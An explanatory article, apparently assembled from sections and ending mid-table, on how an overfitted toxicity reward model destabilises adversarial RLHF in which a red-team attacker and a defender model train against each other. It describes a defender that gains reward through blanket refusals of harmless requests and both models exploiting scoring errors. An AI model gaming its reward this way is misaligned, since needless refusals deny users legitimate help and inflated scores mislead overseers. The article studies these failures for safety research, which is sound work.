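# Reward model overfitting and its effect on stability and mode collapse in adversarial RLHF training

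## How reward models are trained and used to train two models against each other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to match people's preferences. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to score any reply. The language model is then trained to write replies that score well. Adversarial RLHF trains two language models at the same time. An attacker learns to write messages that draw out harmful replies, a defender learns to answer them safely, and one reward model scores both.

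A reward model overfits when it matches its training comparisons so closely that it judges new ones less accurately. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang et al., 2023) reports that an overfitted reward model made adversarial training less stable and the output more repetitive, in experiments on models of 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. Most of the training method comes from ordinary RLHF with a single language model.

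### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The RLHF that followed had three steps.

The first step was to collect comparisons. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, so ranking yields many comparisons for little work. In the second step, the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. In the third, they used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm to train the language model to write replies that score higher.

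The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, since the contractors never gave scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the gap:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two replies have the same score, each has an even chance of being preferred. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, which rises to 88% at 2 points and over 99% at 5. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher than the other and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

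Disagreement among human labelers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices without overfitting. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the contractors' choices predicted that group's choices with 72% accuracy and other contractors' choices with just under 70%. A reward model that predicted nearly all of its training comparisons would have to be learning quirks of individual judgements as well as what the judgements have in common.

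The predicted preference between two replies depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to one prompt therefore changes neither the predictions nor the training loss. Because comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't determine where zero lies, the zero point has to be set by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example replies written by contractors averaged zero.

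### Training the language model on the score

In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective. For a prompt $x$ and replies $y$, the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

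The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a weight $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ permits more drift. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's replies, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each reply is under the policy as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero if nothing has changed. A reply that has become ten times as likely enters the average as 2.3.

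PPO works towards this objective by trial and error. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the penalty for drift from the scores. PPO then makes replies that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while discouraging large changes to the policy in any one update.

The objective also has an exact solution, which is worth knowing because it shows where the training is headed:

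$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the factor $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rearranging the objective gives $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The policy $\pi$ does not affect the second term, and the KL divergence in the first is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

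Suppose the starting model gives one reply 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer one scores 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the rarer reply's share rises to 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 86%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the first reply almost never appears. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt has no effect, because it multiplies every reply's probability by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

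Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer. The first reason matters because the reward model learns from the starting model's replies, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Once training has changed the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data.

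In practice the KL penalty is often very small. Wolf and colleagues set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.0001. At the exact optimum, if one reply scored one point higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities would be $e^{10{,}000}$ times what it was under the reference model, which no real run comes near. With a $\beta$ that small, the policy is limited mostly by the number of training steps and PPO's built-in restraint on large updates.

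### Overfitting, overoptimisation and mode collapse

A reward model can overfit before policy training begins. Ouyang and colleagues saw this when they shuffled all their comparison pairs into one dataset. When a contractor ranked nine replies, each one appeared in eight pairs, and the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step, and accuracy on unseen comparisons then rose markedly.

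Overoptimisation happens later, in the policy. The reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the replies starts to fall. Observing this requires a measure of true quality, but human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then trained the policy on a small model's score, the proxy reward, and tracked the large model's score, the gold reward, which first rose and then fell. Wolf and colleagues later saw performance break down and the gold reward turn negative in a single round of RLHF, when the policy was about 200 units of KL divergence from its start.

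In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty earned no more gold reward than policies trained without it, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The amount of comparison data has a clearer effect. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons produced the same gold reward as one pass, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for this relation, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence.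 By this formula, the sensible limit on KL rises only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL. That figure does not carry over directly to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than selection does for the same improvement.

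In mode collapse, a model's output narrows to a few repeated patterns. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker trained against a defender that never changed. Of its attacks, 54.7% were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing, and most of these were variations on asking for the best way to steal or kill.

The three often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them. Another is loose terminology. Wolf and colleagues describe overoptimisation as models that "overfit to the reward function", although the problem there is in the policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation more carefully. A model overfits when it does well on the examples it has seen but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the model really has become better at earning the score, but the score was the wrong target.

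So overfitting, overoptimisation and mode collapse can each occur without the others. If people tend to favour long, confident replies, a reward model with unlimited data will learn that preference correctly, and the policy will still pad its answers until they are less useful. This is overoptimisation without overfitting, and the padded answers may be as varied as before. An overfitted reward model does little damage to a policy that trains on it only briefly. Mode collapse can occur even when the scores are correct, because with a small enough $\beta$ the exact solution above puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring reply to each prompt.

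### Two models and one toxicity model

Adversarial training keeps the reward model and the PPO step but trains a second model as well. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, a red team model attacks and a blue team model defends. The reward model is a toxicity model that scores how harmful the blue team model's reply is, given the message that prompted it. Like other reward models, it learns from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, but the comparisons concern safety and a higher score means more harm. All three models started from the same 3-billion-parameter chat model, StableLM.

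Each training dialogue has three rounds. The first attack comes from a dataset of prompts, and the red team model writes the later ones based on the conversation so far. The blue team model replies to each attack, and the toxicity model scores every round. The red team model's reward is this score plus a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones, and the blue team model's reward is the negative of that total. PPO updates the two models in turns, keeping one's parameters frozen while it trains the other.

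Training uses no human judgement once it has started. Ma and colleagues remark that the toxicity model in effect becomes the environment for the two models, so its errors shape the behaviour of both. The toxicity score is $t + e$, where $t$ is the real harm in a reply and $e$ is the toxicity model's error. The red team model trains to make $t + e$ large and the blue team model trains to make it small, but neither can distinguish $t$ from $e$.

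In one example from Ma and colleagues, a red team model had taken to asking for news headlines about Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 wrote two bland ones, about a trade deal with China and a controversial tweet. The toxicity model scored the exchange at 15, where anything above zero counts as harmful, but Perspective API, a widely used detector of abusive text, did not flag it. Ma and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing standards of harm, but a headline about a trade deal is hard to call highly harmful by any standard. Scores like these reward the red team model for asking for headlines and would reward the blue team model for refusing to write them. Both models' rewards would rise steadily without the blue team model becoming any safer.

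Opposite rewards do not necessarily cancel the reward model's error. When the red team model exploits the error, the blue team model is rewarded for lowering the score. It can do that by refusing a harmless request as easily as by refusing a dangerous one, and the error then persists in its behaviour as a needless refusal.

In ordinary RLHF the prompts come from a fixed list, but here the attacker writes them. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt makes no difference to the blue team model, which can only choose among replies to the prompt it is given. The red team model can exploit such a constant, because a prompt whose replies all score 5 points too high counts as a better attack than one whose replies are scored correctly. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot reveal this offset, so the training data do little to correct it, and the attacker's search will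 tend to find the prompts where it is largest.

Each model's output is also training material for the other. If the red team model repeats a few high-reward questions, the blue team model trains on little else. The red team model, in turn, gets little guidance on which attacks are better if the blue team model gives the same refusal to everything. Ma and colleagues warn that collapse in one model can therefore make both models' output repetitive, especially once the dialogue is so far from the toxicity model's training data that its scores are meaningless.

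## The experiment with toxicity models trained on 30,000 and 300,000 entries

Ma and colleagues trained one toxicity model on 30,000 entries from a safety dataset and another on 300,000. They noticed some overfitting in the first and ran the same adversarial training with each. They first posted their paper in 2023 and added this comparison, which takes up only a few paragraphs of an appendix, in a later version that cites work from 2024.

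### The Gamified Red-teaming Solver

Both runs used an algorithm that Ma and colleagues call the Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS). It adapts policy-space response oracles, a method for games with too many strategies to list. The method solves a small version of the game, finds a strategy that does well against that solution, adds it to the game and solves the game again. In GRTS, each strategy is a language model. The algorithm keeps one population of red team models and one of blue team models, and adds a model to each in every iteration.

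The blue population starts with the StableLM chat model as released. The red population starts with the same model after fine-tuning on hostile conversations, which gives it some ability to attack. From there the loop has five steps:

1. Each red team model holds three-round dialogues with each blue team model. The toxicity model scores the replies, and the average score for each pairing goes into a payoff matrix.
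2. A solver works out from the matrix how often each side should use each of its models. The result is a mixture for each side.
3. A new red team model trains with PPO against blue team models sampled from the blue mixture. This takes about 20,000 dialogues, or 60,000 rounds.
4. A new blue team model trains in the same way against the red population.
5. The new models join their populations, and the loop returns to the first step to fill in the missing entries of the matrix.

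In steps 3 and 4, PPO searches for a best response, the policy that scores highest against the given mixture of opponents. The game is zero-sum because the two sides' rewards are opposite.

A small invented example shows what the solver does. Suppose each side has two models, and the average toxicity scores are these:

| | Blue model 1 | Blue model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red model 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Red model 2 | −1 | 3 |

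If the red side always used its first model, the blue side would always respond with its second, and the score would be −2. The red side does better by mixing its models. At the equilibrium, it uses its first model 40% of the time and the blue side uses each of its models half the time. The average score is then 1, and neither side can change it by switching models alone. The next red team model would therefore train against both blue team models equally often.

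This loop uses the toxicity model's scores both as the reward for PPO and as the entries of the matrix. Suppose the toxicity model wrongly scores the pairing of the two first models at 14 instead of 4. The blue side's equilibrium mixture then uses its first model only a quarter of the time, so the next attacker trains against it much less. Multiplying every score by the same factor, such as three, can affect the PPO steps but not the equilibrium mixtures. Errors that differ between pairings can affect both. How much such errors changed the mixtures in practice depends on the solver. The main algorithm computes the mixture from the matrix, but the appendix's procedure for measuring exploitability (the total that both sides could gain by switching to best responses) weights every model equally.

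Each new red team model starts from the fine-tuned attacker, not from the previous red team model, and Ma and colleagues describe the blue team's procedure as similar. If an attacker collapses into one question, the next attacker therefore doesn't start from its weights. The collapsed attacker does stay in the population, where later blue team models may train against it. Under this scheme, severe mode collapse has to develop during the training of a single best response, or the opponents and the toxicity model have to cause it again in each new model.

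GRTS also has a built-in defence against repetition. The new model maximises

$$U(\pi,\ \text{opponents}) \;+\; \tau\, f(\text{population} \cup \{\pi\})$$

where $U$ is its average payoff against the opponents and $f$ adds up the distances between the models in its population, judged by the meaning of what they write. The weight $\tau$ sets how much a new model gains from being different. Ma and colleagues argue that the loop approaches an equilibrium if $f$ is concave and $\tau$ shrinks towards zero. Their proof takes the payoffs as given, so it applies to the game as the toxicity model scores it, accurately or not. It also needs best responses that are close to exact, and 60,000 rounds of PPO may not find them.

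### Settings

Ma and colleagues turned the 3-billion-parameter StableLM into a toxicity model by adding a layer that outputs the score. To save memory, they trained the two language models with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed.

The KL weight $\beta$ was 0.04. By the exact solution given earlier, a one-point lead in score would multiply a reply's probability relative to another's by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so the penalty would do little to hold back a policy trained to the optimum. PPO's clip range was 0.3, so once an update has made a choice 30% more or less likely, PPO stops rewarding further movement in that direction. The published settings include no normalisation of the toxicity scores, which can be large. The exchange about headlines described above scored 15.

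Ma and colleagues describe another term in the blue team model's objective, taken from InstructGPT, that rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary training text. The term has a weight of 8 in their settings and is meant to keep the model able to follow instructions while it learns to be safe.

During training, each message could be at most 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. A stock refusal can fill most of a reply that short, which leaves the defender little room for variety even when training is going well.

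### The two runs

The entries came from Safe-RLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues say it has 300,000 entries, so the larger training set was probably the full dataset. They used the same open-source code and method for both toxicity models. The model trained on less data showed what they call "a certain degree of over-fitting".

They then ran GRTS with each toxicity model and plotted the rewards. With the larger dataset, the red and blue teams' rewards changed slowly and moderately, and each side improved in turn. Some oscillation is expected in this kind of training, because toxicity should rise while the attacker trains and fall while the defender trains.

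With the smaller dataset, the rewards were on a much larger scale and training was "much more unstable". Ma and colleagues also read the dialogues from both runs and found significantly more severe mode collapse with the overfitted model.

The larger scale of the scores makes the curves harder to interpret. If a toxicity model ranked replies the same way but tripled every score, the same dialogues would produce swings three times as large. The dialogues are better evidence that behaviour had changed, because their wording does not depend on the units of the score. But they are more direct evidence about mode collapse than about instability, since a model can become repetitive gradually as well as suddenly.

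Some repetition probably occurred with the better toxicity model too. Ma and colleagues separately observed that the blue team model kept earning higher rewards by opening with "As an AI Language Model" and declining to answer, though they don't tie this to the overfitted model. To stop it, they filtered out replies containing typical refusal phrases before scoring, but the blue team model still refused in many other ways. The comparison is therefore best read as one between more and less mode collapse, and the toxicity model's high scores for refusals may have contributed to the collapse in both runs.

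### Missing measurements

Ma and colleagues don't report either toxicity model's accuracy on unseen comparisons, which would show how severe the overfitting was. A model that judged 70% of new comparisons correctly and one that judged 55% correctly could both count as overfitted, but the second would be little better than chance. It is therefore unclear whether slight overfitting is enough to disturb adversarial training or whether the toxicity model has to be nearly useless on new dialogues.

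Ma and colleagues also don't say how long they trained the model with less data. The published settings for the toxicity model are three passes over the data in batches of 128, which comes to about 7,000 updates on 300,000 entries but only about 700 on 30,000. If they instead matched the number of updates, the second model went over its data about 30 times. Three passes would mean less training as well as less data, while 30 would give the model many more chances to memorise individual judgements. They say the experimental settings were the same, which fits three passes better but isn't conclusive.

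They were more explicit about a different experiment, in which they varied the number of rounds per dialogue from one to five. They kept the total at 60,000 rounds by using 60,000 one-round dialogues, 30,000 two-round dialogues, and so on down to 12,000 five-round dialogues. They gave no similar breakdown for the comparison of toxicity models.

Ma and colleagues also don't report the number of runs. Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, and here random variation on each side also affects the other side's training. If there was one run per toxicity model, part of the difference could be chance. A very large difference would make that less likely, but they describe it only in words and give no measure of the swings, such as the variance of the reward.

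The claim of mode collapse also rests on their reading of the dialogues. They measured textual diversity in other experiments but report no value for these two runs. They also don't say which side collapsed, though a red team model that repeats one question is a different failure from a blue team model that repeats one refusal.

### Differences between the runs besides overfitting

Changing the size of the dataset changed several things at once.

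The most obvious difference is the amount of data. More comparisons average out more of the noise in individual judgements, even for a model that stops training before it overfits. Gao and colleagues found that additional comparisons improved gold reward and repeated passes did not, which suggests that quantity itself matters. A toxicity model trained on 30,000 entries might therefore have guided the game badly even if Ma and colleagues had prevented the overfitting.

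Coverage also changed with the size of the training set. If the smaller subset was a random sample, a type of harm found once in every 1,000 entries would appear about 300 times in the larger set and 30 times in the smaller. The attacker's search is likely to move towards such thinly covered areas, because harmless replies are most likely to get high scores there. A toxicity model with poor coverage can fail in these areas without having memorised any of its training data.

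The two toxicity models also differed in how many of the dialogues' opening prompts they had trained on. The first message of each dialogue came from a set of 20,000 Safe-RLHF prompts. If the larger subset was the whole dataset, the model trained on it had already encountered all of these prompts, though not the blue team model's replies. A random tenth of the data would include only about a tenth of the prompts, or more if prompts recur across entries. The overfitted model may therefore have encountered unfamiliar prompts from the first round, before the red team model had written anything.

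The toxicity models also differed in reward scale, which matters because the KL penalty and the diversity bonus are weighed against the toxicity score. If scores triple while $\beta$ and $\tau$ stay the same, the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the bonus for differing from earlier models both shrink relative to the score. The published settings list no value for $\tau$, so the size of the second effect is unknown. Both effects would favour a narrow policy that scores well, even if the overfitted model ranked every reply correctly.

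The word "overfitting" suggests ranking errors, and the toxicity model trained on 30,000 entries presumably made more of them than the one trained on 300,000. Unlike a change of scale, these errors can make an attack look successful when the reply is harmless, and dividing all the scores by a constant would not remove them.

Ma and colleagues could have isolated the effect of scale with a simple control: dividing the overfitted model's scores by a constant, so that they had the same spread as the other model's, and running the training again. If the instability and mode collapse had disappeared, the size of the scores would have been the cause; otherwise, the cause would lie in the data or the errors. The experiment supports the claim that training went worse with the toxicity model built on less data, but it doesn't show how much of the damage overfitting caused by itself.

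### Later models

StableLM is a small model from 2023, so the result may not hold for current models. A toxicity model with a stronger backbone might learn more from 30,000 entries, but a stronger attacker might also find its errors faster. A limited search found no replication of the comparison using models from 2025 or 2026.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also describes training an attacker and a defender together, but with a different reward, in which an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. An overfitted reward model cannot inflate scores beyond those limits, but it can still give a harmless reply a negative score. The paper proves that at equilibrium the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt, but it defines a safe reply as one that the reward model scores at zero or above. The proof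 therefore does not establish whether replies are actually safe when the reward model is wrong, which is the condition that Ma and colleagues' comparison was meant to examine.

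## What is measured in repeated adversarial training, and how an overfit reward model distorts it

Ma and colleagues measured safety with the same toxicity model that supplied the rewards, so that model's errors distort both the training and the measurements. Some measures depend on the size of the scores, some on where zero is set on the scale, and some only on the text.

### Mean toxicity and attack success rate

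Mean toxicity is the average score of the blue team model's replies. The attack success rate is the share of exchanges in which the reply scores above zero, which counts as harmful here.

Suppose five replies score 9, 3, −1, −2 and −4. The mean is 1 and the attack success rate is 40%. If the toxicity model multiplied every score by five, the mean would be 5 and the attack success rate would still be 40%. If it added 3 to every score, the mean would be 4 and the attack success rate would be 80%. Both changes leave the replies in the same order, so neither would affect accuracy on comparisons. Ma and colleagues did not normalise the scores during training because they found that normalising did not improve accuracy, but a problem with scale would not show up in accuracy on comparisons.

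The two measures can also diverge. In one test, an attacker from the twelfth iteration of GRTS attacked OpenChat-3.5, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The attack success rate was 40% in the first round, which used prompts from the dataset, then 52% and 56% in the next two rounds, which used prompts the attacker wrote. Mean toxicity rose from −0.54 to 3.46 and then 7.76. Between the last two rounds, the mean more than doubled while the success rate rose by only 4 percentage points, so most of the increase in the mean came from more extreme scores. Either the replies became more harmful or the attacks moved towards text that the toxicity model overrates, and these two measures are not enough to tell which.

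Low attack success rates are also hard to interpret. On the prompts that open each dialogue, the attack success rate against the blue team fell from 52% to 1% during GRTS. The blue team had trained on those prompts, and training rewarded it equally for safe replies and for harmful ones that the toxicity model missed. If 100 replies include ten harmful ones and the toxicity model misses nine of them, the measured rate is 1% and the true rate is 10%.

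### What fixes the zero point

The attack success rate depends entirely on the zero point of the toxicity model's scores. Ma and colleagues say they trained the toxicity model with the standard Bradley–Terry model, which would leave that point arbitrary. But they say in their appendix that they used the code for the Safe-RLHF cost model, and the published method for that model does fix zero.

A cost model is a toxicity model under another name. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained theirs on two kinds of annotation. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as safe or harmful, and a reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also ranked replies to the same prompt by how harmful they were. If reply $w$ is more harmful than reply $l$, the loss for the pair is

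$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_w C_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $C$ is a reply's score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. The other two push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues explain these two terms as further comparisons, between each reply and an imaginary one on the border between safe and harmful, which scores zero.

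A safe reply that scores −2 has a label penalty of about 0.13. Adding 10 to every score would leave the comparison term unchanged but raise that penalty to about 8, so the zero point is no longer arbitrary. At least on prompts that resemble the training data, the labels also limit errors that raise all scores for one prompt, which a red team model could otherwise exploit.

Ma and colleagues justify their zero threshold by saying it fits the assumptions in the toxicity model's loss. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they used the labels. Other researchers have used the threshold without the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a cost model that uses the Bradley–Terry loss without additional terms, but it still treats scores above zero as harmful.

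Even with labels, the threshold misclassifies some replies. The cost models that Dai and colleagues trained in three successive rounds correctly classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test replies using a threshold of zero. If a model with 86% accuracy were equally likely to misclassify safe and harmful replies, the measured attack success rate would be 14% for a defender that never gave a harmful reply. An overfitted model would probably make more such errors.

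Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, expect the comparisons to overwhelm the labels, because $K$ replies to a prompt give $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. In their worked example with five replies, a reply labelled safe ends up at about +0.1 because the data repeatedly rank it as more harmful than an even safer reply.

The example does not match the loss above, which includes two labels with every comparison, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. The example also fixes the safer reply's score at −0.9. Even with that score fixed, the other reply's best score would be −0.45 if there were one label per comparison. If both scores could move, both could be below zero and in the right order. The loss therefore doesn't force safe replies to score above zero, although a model trained on noisy data may still score them that way.

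The same paper's experiment is more worrying. Pandit and colleagues scored 1,000 replies with both the Safe-RLHF cost model and their own classifier, trained on safe and harmful labels. The cost model rated only 94 replies safe, an attack success rate of 90.6%, while the classifier rated 786 safe, a rate of 21.4%. Human experts confirmed that 714 of those 786 were safe, so at most 28.6% of the 1,000 replies were harmful. They confirmed only 86 of the 94 replies that the cost model rated safe, so it must have flagged at least 628 safe replies as harmful.

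This comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival model, and it is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which human labellers for Dai and colleagues judged only 2.45% of replies harmful after the third round of training. The prompts were different, and the later test set included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training. Even so, two judges can disagree enough about the same text to make a fairly safe defender look very unsafe.

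### Exploitability

Attack success rates describe particular pairings. Exploitability measures how much the two sides could gain in total if each switched to its best response while the other stayed the same. If $U$ is the average toxicity score, which the red side raises and the blue side lowers, the formula that Ma and colleagues use simplifies to

$$\text{Exploitability} = \max_{\text{red}} U(\text{red},\ \text{current blue}) \;-\; \min_{\text{blue}} U(\text{current red},\ \text{blue})$$

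In the invented game from the previous section, the first red team model scored 4 and −2 against the two blue team models, and the second scored −1 and 3. If both sides use each of their models half the time, the average score is 1. Either red team model averages 1 against that blue mixture, so the red side can't gain by switching. The blue side can lower the average from 1 to 0.5 by always using its second model, so exploitability is 0.5. It would be zero at the equilibrium.

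Multiplying every score by five raises exploitability from 0.5 to 2.5, even though no model behaves differently. Adding a constant to every score does not change exploitability, because the constant cancels. The attack success rate instead depends on the zero point of the scores and not on their scale.

Errors in individual pairings can distort exploitability more. If the toxicity model scored the first pairing at 14 instead of 4, exploitability would rise from 0.5 to 5.5. If the toxicity model instead misses harm that a new attacker reliably draws out, the attacker's scores are low and exploitability may not rise, which hides a real weakness.

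Ma and colleagues report that exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, which they interpret as an approach to equilibrium. The same figures would mean something different if they came from an overfitted toxicity model with larger scores. In their separate matches between trained models, average scores ranged from −9.65 to 10.02. As a rough comparison, exploitability fell from 32% of that range to 4%. Such ratios are easier to compare across reward models than the raw numbers.

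Gao and colleagues correct the scores more carefully. After their experiments, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the proxy reward models' scores so that the predicted preferences fitted held-out comparisons as well as possible. Suppose an overfitted model gives typical pairs a gap of about 2.9 points, which implies 95% confidence, but is right only 70% of the time. A 70% chance corresponds to a gap of 0.85, so its scores should be divided by about 3.5. This would put two runs' exploitability on a comparable scale, but it would not undo the effect of the larger scores on training.

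Exploitability computed from the payoff matrix, as the implementation notes describe, is only a lower bound, because the definition lets each side switch only to models already in its population and the matrix contains only those models. The background material gives a stricter version that uses newly trained best responses. Suppose the game above is at equilibrium, with an average score of 1, and an attacker outside the population would score 6 against both blue team models. The calculation inside the population gives zero, but the red side could gain 5 points by adopting that attacker.

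The starting value of 6.2 is odd on this reading. GRTS begins with one model per side, so neither side has another model to switch to, and exploitability within the population must be zero. The 6.2 must have been measured either later, after new models had joined, or using newly trained best responses.

If the figures do come from the payoff matrix, mode collapse could have contributed to the fall in exploitability. If successive attackers ask the same questions, they get similar scores and, under the procedure's equal weights, make up a growing share of the red mixture. Switching between them gains almost nothing, so exploitability falls even though the red side has stopped finding new attacks.

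### Diversity

None of the measures described so far can detect repetition, because each averages the toxicity model's scores for individual exchanges. An attacker that asks 100 different questions, each scoring 5, has the same mean toxicity and attack success rate as one that asks the same question 100 times and scores 5 each time. Measuring repetition requires comparing outputs with each other.

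*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites an example from Pandey's study of deployed AI systems, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The example is second-hand and doesn't concern adversarial training, but it shows that a score averaged over single outputs may change little when diversity falls. Bajaj also distinguishes failures that an available but unused measure would detect from those that need a new source of evidence. Mode collapse belongs to the first group because researchers already have the text they need to measure diversity. Errors in the toxicity model usually belong to the second because someone else has to judge the replies.

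The simplest diversity measures count shared n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words. "What is the best way to steal a car" contains eight two-word sequences. Replacing "car" with "boat" changes one of them, so the two questions share seven. Their vectors of two-word counts have a cosine similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. If diversity is defined as one minus similarity, it is 0.125. "Tell me how thieves get into locked vehicles" shares no two-word sequence with either question, so its diversity from both is 1, even though it is about much the same thing.

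Ma and colleagues average an n-gram measure of diversity over all pairs of outputs, but they describe it inconsistently. They write that it runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more diversity. Their pseudocode, however, averages cosine similarity, which would give the highest score to an attacker that repeats one sentence. They probably subtracted the similarity from one before plotting, since they interpret falling curves as a loss of diversity. If they plotted what the pseudocode computes, falling curves mean that diversity increased.

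Embedding distance handles paraphrases better. A separate model turns each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and the measure is the average distance between these vectors. The third question above would be fairly close to the other two. The result depends on the embedding model, which may assign similar vectors to two different ways of manipulating a defender because both concern theft.

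BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU applies this to each output, with all the other outputs as references, and averages the results, so a higher value means less diversity. It tends to rise with the number of outputs, because a larger set is more likely to contain a match, so comparisons need samples of equal size.

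The Vendi score estimates how many distinct outputs a set effectively contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of outputs, divides it by the number of outputs and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

For the two questions about stealing a car and a boat, the eigenvalues are 0.9375 and 0.0625 and the score is 1.26, so the pair counts as little more than one question. Adding the question about thieves raises the score to 2.2 with n-gram similarity and raises it less with embeddings.

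The same attacker scores differently on different measures. The table below shows the values for a large sample from an attacker that asks each question on a fixed list equally often, where no two questions share a word.

| Questions in the list | Average pairwise diversity | Self-BLEU | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 100 |

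Average pairwise diversity detects collapse to one or two distinct questions but hardly distinguishes 10 distinct questions from 100. Self-BLEU is 1 in all four cases because every question has an exact copy elsewhere in the sample. The Vendi score separates all four cases, although its value depends on the chosen similarity measure.

A faulty toxicity model can't directly change these diversity measures, because they are computed only from the text. But a diversity measure is no longer an independent check once it is part of the reward, as it was in GRTS, which used a diversity bonus. One attack that Ma and colleagues recorded ended in a long string of asterisks and slashes. Random endings like this reduce the overlap between attacks without adding a new idea, so a bonus for low overlap rewards them. Evaluation should therefore use a measure that isn't part of the reward.

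Diversity also has to be measured within each model. If five attackers each repeat a different question, their pooled output has an average pairwise diversity of 0.8, while each attacker's own diversity is zero. Ma and colleagues sorted the attacks of five red team models by topic and found that the main hate category made up 4% of one model's attacks and 47% of another's. Such differences between models don't show whether any one model's attacks are varied.

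Raising the sampling temperature also increases diversity, because it makes the choice of each word more random without changing what the model has learned. The attackers ran at a temperature of 1 during training and 3 in the tests against other developers' models. For the defender, low diversity may be correct if every prompt is an attack, since similar refusals are then reasonable. Adding harmless prompts to the test would reveal a defender that refuses everything.

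### Checks that do not rely on the toxicity model

Different failures need different checks:

| Failure | Effect on the toxicity model's figures | Check that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
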